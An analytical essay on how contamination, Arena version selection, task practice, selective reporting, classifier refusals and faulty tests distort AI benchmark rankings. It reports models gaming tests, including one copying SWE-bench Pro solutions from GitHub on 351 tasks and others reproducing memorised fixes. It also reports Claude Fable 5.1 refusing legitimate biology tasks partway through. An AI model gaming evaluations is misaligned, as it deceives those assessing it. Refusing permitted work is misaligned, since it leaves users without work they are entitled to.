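Comparing a model's scores on a benchmark and on a new test with similar questions can miss part of the effect of contamination. If training on a benchmark question also helps with new questions of the same type, a contaminated model does well on both tests and its score doesn't drop.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for soft contamination, which is training on items that match test items in content but not in wording. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data, and searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data for the later stages. To find close matches to test items, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged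 whether the closest matches were duplicates.

The search found duplicates of every test item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the competitive programming problems from CodeForces (78% in the first version of the paper). The definition of a duplicate was broad for CodeForces, where the instructions for the final check counted any training problem that gave significant help with a major part of the test problem.

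About half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in Olmo 3's training data word for word. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the training stage that included those puzzles. The leak can account for at most that 4.5-point gain, and other things the model learned in the same stage may have contributed to it.

Olmo 3's developer had tried to remove test items, but standard decontamination filters match long runs of identical words, so they can miss the same exercise in different wording, such as "Add the numbers from 1 to n" and "sum n, n − 1 and so on down to 1". None of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Two models that they trained on Gemini's labels found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set for MBPP and 84% in one for CodeForces, though each was built for a single benchmark.

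To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on a related benchmark, to see whether it had learned something more general:

| Benchmark | Before | Unseen half, after exact copies | Unseen half, after reworded copies | Related benchmark, before and after reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
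| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | ARC Challenge: 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, then 67.0% |

Olmo 3's scores rose by up to 22 points on unseen murder mysteries but barely changed on TrueDetective. The model seems to have become better at only one kind of test, but it scores close to the guessing rate on TrueDetective, so a real improvement might not show up there. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, which are not much like logic puzzles. On HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, the model gained 12 points, so it seems to have learned some programming. The training examples also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from having seen similar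 questions.

Training only on test items is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller share. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They fine-tuned three models for ten passes over 10,000 examples, which included four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR items. The contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than clean versions on the items with copies in the training data, and 10 to 11 points higher on items without copies. For Olmo 3, about 6 of the 11 points on items without copies arose because the clean version got worse in the second half of training.

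This dose may still be too high for most benchmarks. The rate comes from simple Python exercises, which are very common, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Copies of half of one small test made up 5% of the training examples, while an appendix mentions only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among roughly 350 million texts. That is a far lower rate, though the search may have missed many duplicates. But the largest developers train on more data than Olmo 3 was trained on and often have models rewrite texts, which could produce more duplicates.

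### The GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that its training data included reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. These questions made up only about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of pretraining.

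GPQA has no training portion, but the website that hosts it labels all of its test questions "train" by default, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The consortium's software selected questions by label, so reworded GPQA questions in English and German, including the Diamond set, ended up in Soofi S's training data. Outsiders noticed because the training data was public. An audit then found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

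Soofi S's score on the affected GPQA tasks rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during training. The rise was gradual and resembled the model's progress on other tests, so nobody on the team suspected a leak. Some of the rise was probably real improvement.

Comparing Soofi S with Nemotron 3 Nano gives a better estimate of the leak's effect, because the two models have the same architecture and were trained on largely similar data. Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.8 points higher on average across English benchmarks other than GPQA. That suggests the leak added about 8 points. The estimate is very rough, since a gap of 9.6 points on 198 questions has a 95% interval from about 0 to 19. On the German version, Soofi S led by only 4.5 points. Training on material that emphasised reasoning may also have contributed to the gains, and Droste and colleagues considered it the main cause.

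The consortium removed GPQA from the overall averages of all 16 models it had compared, and according to The Decoder the ranking did not change. The leak could still mislead someone who looked only at GPQA.

### Leaks that add little

Sometimes even a complete leak doesn't raise scores. Olmo 3's developers ran a late stage of training twice, once with test items removed and once with them left in (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Contamination substantially raised scores on DROP and SQuAD, which test reading, and on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. The developers' filter flagged all of GSM8K as leaked, yet the model trained on the leaked data did slightly worse on it than the one trained on the cleaned data. The developers of another open model, Marin, had seen the same thing and blamed a mismatch in format between the leaked questions and the test.

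Leaks also made no difference when a test was far too hard or too easy for the model. Scores on a set of LeetCode programming problems were close to zero with or without contamination. On a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, the model already scored near the maximum without contamination.

Developers' own checks often find little contamination, but some of these checks are weak. *HRM-Text* (2026) compares the performance of a model with 0.6 billion parameters on test items that overlapped with its training data to different degrees, and reports no significant effect. The method counts a boost as significant only if it appears in all four groups of items, and it detects overlap by matching sequences of text, so it would miss reworded items. If training on some items also raises scores on the rest, comparing items within one benchmark will understate the effect.

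Contamination can also be similar across models, because all developers can collect the same public web pages. The models' order then changes little. Reddy M and Karmakar hid a word or a wrong answer option in MMLU questions and asked six models to restore it. Each model seemed to recognise between 66% and 77% of the questions. These figures don't prove memorisation, because models can often guess a missing word from context, but one would expect such a narrow range if exposure were about equal.

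Their other test, in which GPT-4o reworded 100 MMLU questions, is less reassuring. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6 points on the reworded questions, while GPT-4o gained 8.9. Llama may have relied more on familiar wording, or GPT-4o may do better on questions in its own wording. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, scored only 29% on the original questions, so something was probably wrong with the set-up.

Contamination puts a clean model at a disadvantage even when it raises all its rivals' scores equally. If each rival gains 5 points from leaked questions, an equally capable model whose developer filtered its training data thoroughly will score 5 points below them.

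### How many points, by type of benchmark

The table gives rough judgements of how far a clean model might score below an equally able but contaminated rival. The last column gives the possible gap when the leak is heavy or late.

| Type of benchmark | Plausible deficit, in points | With a heavy or late leak |
|---|---|---|
| Easy public tests such as GSM8K, strong models | 0–2 | 5 |
| Easy public tests such as GSM8K, small or weak models | 0–4 | 8 |
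| Broad knowledge tests such as MMLU | 0–3 | 5 |
| Hard public science questions such as GPQA Diamond | 0–8 | 17 |
| Published mathematics contests such as AIME | 0–10 | 18 |
| Common programming exercises and puzzles | 0–11 | 22 |
| New or secret questions | about 0 | a few, if they resemble public ones |

Most of the larger gains from contamination come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. A leading model with a true accuracy of 90% can't gain more than 10 points from a leak, but the leaders on GPQA Diamond score so close together that even a small leak could account for the whole gap between two of them. An uncontaminated model that is 30 points behind on one of these tests almost certainly trails for some reason besides its competitors' contamination.

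## How far tuning and selective reporting raise competitors' scores

A model can outscore an equally able one without having been trained on any test items. Its developer may have tried many versions and published the best one, trained the model on the kind of task in the test, or announced only favorable results. A model whose developer did none of this can lose from a point or two to about 30 places in a ranking, depending on which of these methods competitors used.

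### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names, see how visitors vote, and decide which version to release. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of the site's head-to-head battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find out who was testing privately, they also collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that can read images.

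Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. They began investigating after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model less often than its rivals.

Testing many versions helps even if they are all equally good. Each version's rating is its true level plus some luck, and the developer keeps the luckiest. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard error σ, the best of N equal versions exceeds its true level on average by

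σ · ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The integral is 0.56 for two versions and 2.00 for 27, so the best of 27 should look about two standard errors better than it is.

Arena ratings use the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A win rate from n votes has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and near 50% each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points. The standard error of a rating is therefore roughly 347/√n points, ignoring ties and uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.

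| Equal versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Points, with 1,000 votes each | With 2,000 votes | With 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 17 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. That is roughly one model for every four points, so a developer who entered one version could rank three to five places below an equally good rival who entered 27.

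### What fresh votes correct

The site's organisers dispute much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. That is true, since the difference has a standard error of about 15 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Picking the best of several identical entries raises a score by exploiting that noise.

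The organisers have a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the gain from private testing and reports it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena side, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose themselves. The organisers' own simulation started from real votes and found a gain of about 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives 14 points, so luck alone can't produce 100.

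LMArena also replies that the bias disappears as new people vote. Suppose the chosen version had n votes before its release and gets m afterwards, and the site counts them all equally. New votes carry no selection bias, so an initial bias of b points shrinks to

b · n / (n + m).

With 27 versions and 2,000 votes each, the bias starts at about 16 points, then falls to 8 after another 2,000 votes and below 2 after another 18,000. The organisers said that if more than 10 versions had been in testing at once, they would label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By this formula, half the bias would remain when they removed the label. Discarding the votes from before the release would eliminate the bias immediately.

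New votes don't remove the gain from choosing a version that voters really prefer, which is probably larger than the gain from luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a bigger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Suppose the true levels of a developer's versions vary with a standard deviation τ of 20 points, and luck adds a standard error σ of 8. The best of 27 will then appear 2√(τ² + σ²), or 43 points, above the average version. Multiplying this lead by τ²/(τ² + σ²) gives the real part, 37 points, which remains however many people vote. At one model per four points, that raises the developer's rank by about nine places.

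The organisers see nothing wrong with that, because they consider helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. Someone who wants a chatbot that Arena's visitors like can agree. But a reader who takes the rank as a measure of general ability could be misled, because the extra 37 points may come from a friendlier tone or a better layout. The organisers add that their testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. That makes the rules fairer, but it doesn't help a small company with only one version to enter.

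### Second place and 32nd place

Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025 and announced that one of the new models, Maverick, had come second on Chatbot Arena. The entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The Decoder reported that Meta said it had used an "experimental chat version". But according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Chatbot Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries.

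The site's style control option adjusts ratings for factors such as the length and formatting of replies. With it on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth.

After complaints, the organisers published more than 2,000 of the customised Maverick's battles so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please human voters. They also changed their policies and added the version Meta had actually released, which was in 32nd place by 11 April, according to a post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Later that month, when Zuckerberg said in his interview how easy such tuning had been, the released version was 35th.

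Meta said it experiments with many custom versions. It also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained on test items, which an executive denied at the time (Fortune, 2026).

The episode is the clearest measure of what tuning for this benchmark can do, because both entries were versions of the same model. The tuned, experimental version ranked 30 places higher. If the models in between were spaced like those around Aya-Vision, that gap would be about 120 points, far more than the 22 or so that the luckiest of 27 equally good versions could gain. Voters must therefore have preferred the experimental version's replies. Style control removed only three of the 30 places, so it can't be relied on to undo this kind of tuning. In April 2025, an untuned model's 32nd place was little reason to think it worse than a tuned model in second.

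### Training on what voters ask

Developers also learn from the Arena's prompts. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model, while a company whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data from its battles. The site also shows some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka.

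Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The organisers respond that open models make up 40.9% of the site's battles. Most of the disagreement is about categories, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at another 8.9%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

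The data is valuable because visitors submit some of the same prompts again. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To test the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of material, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of it. They then compared each copy's replies with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, so the Arena data had not made them more knowledgeable.

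On the Arena's scale, the first copy's 23.5% win rate puts it about 205 points behind Llama, the second's 42.7% puts it 51 points behind, and the third's 49.9% puts it level. In practice, a rival would gain less than the full 205 points, since most developers have at least some data of this kind. A more realistic gain is the difference between the second and third copies, which is about 50 points, or 12 places at the spacing used above.

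LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts scored by an automatic judge, GPT-4o, with no human votes. Rankings on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6% with those on the Arena, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on such prompts, because GPT-4o's scores and human votes may be swayed by different features of an answer. The 50 points are better read as a sign that the effect could be large than as an estimate of its size.

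A model can also fall in the rankings after the site stops showing it to users. The site had all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while the mix of questions kept changing. Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% of the total between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was retired early would gain little in the rankings from that ability. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. Singh and colleagues did not show how often this has happened on the real leaderboard.

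### Practice at the task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but that this lead disappeared once all the models had equal practice with the type of question in each test. To check that practice could create such a lead, they gave copies of the older models one pass through the practice material. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When both groups then received further practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test. So practice alone could produce a lead as large as the newer models had.

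Equal practice also removed Qwen 1.5's lead over Llama 2 and Pythia. Before it, Qwen 1.5 beat both at any given amount of training computation, and afterward the three model families did about equally well. Qwen's developer had included instructions and answers in the initial training data, while Pythia's data probably contained very little of that sort.

Practice also lowered the size at which models began to beat guessing on MMLU. Before practice, the older models had to be about the size of Pythia 6.9B to do so. After 64,000 practice questions, Pythia 410M also beat guessing, with about a seventeenth as many parameters.

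On the usual scores, the best results for a given amount of computation had improved a great deal since November 2023, but when the models had equal practice, the improvement was only about a sixth as large.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later extended equal practice to 24 benchmarks, and Wang and Heckel devised a much shorter form of it.

A 2023 model without training on these kinds of task could therefore score 7 to 9 points lower on MMLU and about 20 points lower on GSM8K than a model with it. Today the gap should be close to zero for any serious developer's model, because training on multiple choice and school mathematics has become standard. The 2023 figures are a better guide to new types of task, such as operating a computer through many steps, while only some developers train for them. This is an extrapolation, because nobody has run the same experiment on agents.

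### Choosing which results to announce

Most people first see a model's scores in its launch announcement, where the developer picks the benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in the announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model.

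The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468²) and the tenth most popular about 6% of the time. Readers often can't compare two new models on the same test.

For 36 of the benchmarks, the developer reporting its own model's score had at least partly created the test. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. A company naturally builds a test around what it is working on, so a rival's low score on that test may show little except different priorities.

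Announcements also differ in how they label the same benchmark. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or skills for agents. The same low score may therefore make a model look weak at reasoning in one announcement and weak at coding in another.

Baack and colleagues don't estimate how much this disadvantages the models left out of an announcement, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose two models have the same average score over all benchmarks, and the gap between them on any one benchmark varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 5 points is an assumption, but it is close to the 4.8-point error that Zeng and Papailiopoulos had when predicting one score from five others. If the first model's developer publishes only the half of the benchmarks on which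 its model does best against the other, the average published lead is 0.80 × 5, or 4 points. If it publishes only the best quarter, the lead is 1.27 × 5, or 6.4 points.

Selective reporting doesn't lower the second model's score on any particular benchmark. Its low scores in the announcement are real, but they are a biased sample because the announcement leaves out the tests it would have won. This kind of selection causes no loss on a benchmark that every developer reports.

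A missing score is harder to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* warns against reading one as a bad result, since a developer may skip a test because it is saturated or because running it costs money. The paper also gives a third reason, that the score wouldn't suit the marketing, and only this one is grounds for suspicion.

### Muse Spark 1.3 and the models it did not beat

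Meta's launch of Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026 illustrates how much the choice of opponents and settings matters. Meta reported that the model solved 75.4% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Two days later, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 led the benchmark's public leaderboard with 74% each, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 73%, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026).

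The published coding scores put Muse Spark ahead of every other model on the list, but the list did not include the two strongest models of that week. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted that Anthropic was updating its Fable and Mythos models at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was days away. On the broad capability index in Epoch AI's *Models*, OpenAI's release of 3 September ranks first and Anthropic's of 1 September ranks second. Muse Spark's first place on DeepSWE is therefore not evidence that it was better at coding than GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.1. Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called it "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol at software development but only "competitive" with Fable 5.1.

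The lead over the listed models was also small, at 1.4 points, or between one and two of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. If the tasks are independent, a score of 75.4% has a standard error of √(0.754 × 0.246 / 113), or about 4 points. Meta gave no margin of error.

Meta also ran the model at its "max" reasoning level, which it was holding back for further safety tests, so customers couldn't buy the performance shown in the chart. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reports that Muse Spark, at the highest level on sale, scored 61 on the general index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. That was the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1.

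Meta's comparison also included benchmarks where its model lost, though. Claude Opus 5 was ahead on four others, including OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead on two, one of which was Meta's own. Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard and ran Muse Spark with the same harness. Elsewhere, it generally used the highest comparable score it could find for its rivals, which if anything favours them. On DeepSWE, a listed rival ranked one place lower because of a version of Muse Spark that nobody outside Meta could yet use. The rival trailed that version by 1.4 to 2.4 points, a gap that could be entirely due to chance.

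## Low scores caused by faulty tests, set-up or refusals

Refusals, an unsuitable harness and faulty tests lower a model's score, sometimes by tens of points, even if it is as capable as other models. Contamination, tuning and selective reporting instead make a model look worse by raising the other models' scores.

### Claude Fable 5's refusals

Claude Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond solely because the testers changed how they counted questions it had not answered. Anthropic had put classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, in front of the model to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. Flagged questions never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Most testers used the programming interface, which returned a refusal, and they could then either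 pass the question to Opus 4.8 or mark it wrong.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of the index's tasks set off the classifiers.

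The two GPQA scores also show roughly how well Fable 5 did on the questions it answered. Let r be the share of questions it refused, a its accuracy on the rest, and b the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the refused ones. The two scores are

(1 − r)a and (1 − r)a + rb.

The difference between them, rb, is 37.6 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It answered at most 62.4% of them, so its accuracy on those was at least 0.5556 / 0.624, or 89%. A model that is bad at science would not score that high. But Vals AI saw it refuse nearly every biology question, so the 89% must come mostly from other subjects and is little evidence of how well it does biology.

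Neither published score measures Fable 5's own scientific ability, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one is affected by the classifiers' decisions. Testing the model without classifiers wouldn't help a customer much either, because the public can't use that version.

The low score is more useful to a biologist than the higher one. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* covers 10,552 runs on biology tasks by the next version, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It almost always refused questions about dangerous pathogens, but it also refused some work with less obvious risks, such as assessing how gene variants affect a person's response to a drug. It never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice.

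Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically four commands in, so a user could lose work as well as time. When Fable 5.1 finished a task, LatchBio often found its reasoning better than that of Claude Opus 5. In one task, several programs disagreed about which stretches of DNA were missing from a sample. Fable 5.1 counted only those that at least two programs had found, while Opus 5 accepted every program's findings and counted far too many. So a biologist can conclude from the low score that the product will often fail to finish their tasks, but not that the model knows little biology.

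Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 too, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 taking over when the classifiers intervened. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with and without credit for the tasks on which those models helped:

| Benchmark | Helped tasks counted normally | Helped tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
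| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, the other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 it had help with (16%). The classifiers may have flagged the harder tasks, but the score of 10.69% is still a poor measure of what the model can do when no classifier intervenes.

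Refusals can also change a score after launch. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with an extra cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, even with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model's score on a benchmark of professional services work hardly changed.

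### Correct code that fails the test

Software engineers had checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to make sure they were fair. But by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had created the Verified edition, investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

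In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention.

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a function expects. The project's developers solved this with a new function named get_annotation. The hidden tests try to load a function with that name, but the task description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check whether its solution works.

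The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no fair attempt could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet Vals AI gives Fable 5 a score of 95%, or about 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks. Skill may explain some of those passes, since a strong model can sometimes guess a name from the surrounding code. Memory of the original fix is another likely explanation.

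OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named edit_only that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for another Django problem after seeing part of one sentence from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file that a different fix had changed and reproduced a comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID number, wrote the new rule for valid usernames. OpenAI chose these examples from the strongest cases, so they show that the models had memorised some fixes but not how many.

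Flawed tests and memorised fixes distort scores more together than separately. As with wrong answer keys, a model gains points by matching what the faulty test expects. Suppose 16.4% of the tasks require some unstated detail, and one model remembers half of those details. An equally able model that has never seen the fixes and always misses the details would score about 8 points lower. Leaked answers help strong models less on a sound test, but here the gap stays the same however able both models are, because programming skill doesn't help a model guess an unstated detail such as an arbitrary name. A slightly low score near the top of such a benchmark may therefore mean only that the model hasn't memorised the fixes.

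### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and usually requires longer code changes. Pro looked much harder, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solving about 23% of its tasks, compared with more than 70% for the best models on Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which reports these results, presents them as a sign of how far agents were from handling professional work.

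The day after OpenAI's announcement, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argued against switching to SWE-Bench Pro. Its author had used Claude to help check 100 random tasks. In many, the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one, from the flipt project, a model that implemented the "is not one of" operator correctly would fail. The project's developers had accidentally made the operator behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their tests from before they noticed.

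The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

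Some of those faults can raise scores rather than lower them. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, which lets bad solutions pass. Another 24.7% had other faults, mainly overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions. If fair attempts always failed those tasks, a model could fairly score at most about 75%, but models had already reached 80.3%. They must have passed some of the tasks by guessing or by finding the answers.

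Some models looked up the answers. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a leading model that copied the original solutions from the website GitHub on 351 tasks. When they blocked the site, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark, so a model that solved the tasks itself could score about 16 points lower than an equally able one that looked up the answers.

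Broken tasks can't explain all of the early low scores, however. A model that scored 23.3% missed 76.7 points, and even the engineers' higher count of broken tasks would account for at most 34 of them. Most of the failures in September 2025 must have come from the limits of the models or the harness.

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI also repaired the benchmark. With the help of 23 engineers, they fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 that remain. Some repairs were only a few words long. A task from a project named vuls required the program to list the applications on a Mac. When the models' code couldn't read an application's name, it used the folder name and reported "Sample.app", as the instructions seemed to require. The hidden test accepted only "Sample". Once the instructions mentioned removing ".app", all five systems in the comparison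 solved the task, which none had solved before.

Another fault was in the grader. A correct solution to one flipt task had to change a settings file that the grader also changed before running the hidden tests. The two changes clashed, and the grader recorded a failure without testing the solution. Faults of this kind caused 44 failed runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

The tested models could still have memorised solutions to the repaired benchmark, because all the original solutions were public before the models came out. But a score of 99.4% is now possible, so a score far below that is harder to attribute to faulty tests than it was on the old version.

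### The same model in different harnesses

A sound test can still give a misleading score if the harness doesn't suit the model. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on 39 of these tasks in several harnesses. Two of these, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, are coding agents that each company makes for its own models. OpenCode works with models from many companies, and researchers built CORE-Agent for this benchmark.

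| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| The developer's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 94.9% | 92.3% |

GPT-5.4 is 49 points behind Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent but slightly ahead when each model runs in its developer's own harness. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, using a medium amount of reasoning in both, so the difference comes from the harness or from chance. Chance is very unlikely because the 95% intervals, 83% to 99% and 36% to 66%, are far apart. The other comparisons are less exact because the reasoning settings differ.

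GPT-5.4 failed only two tasks in Codex CLI, but it accounted for 19 of the 26 CORE-Agent failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified. Without the Codex CLI result, the CORE-Agent failures would have looked like a lack of ability. In 14 of the 26, the model had calculated the wrong quantity, a mistake one would expect from a model that doesn't understand the paper.

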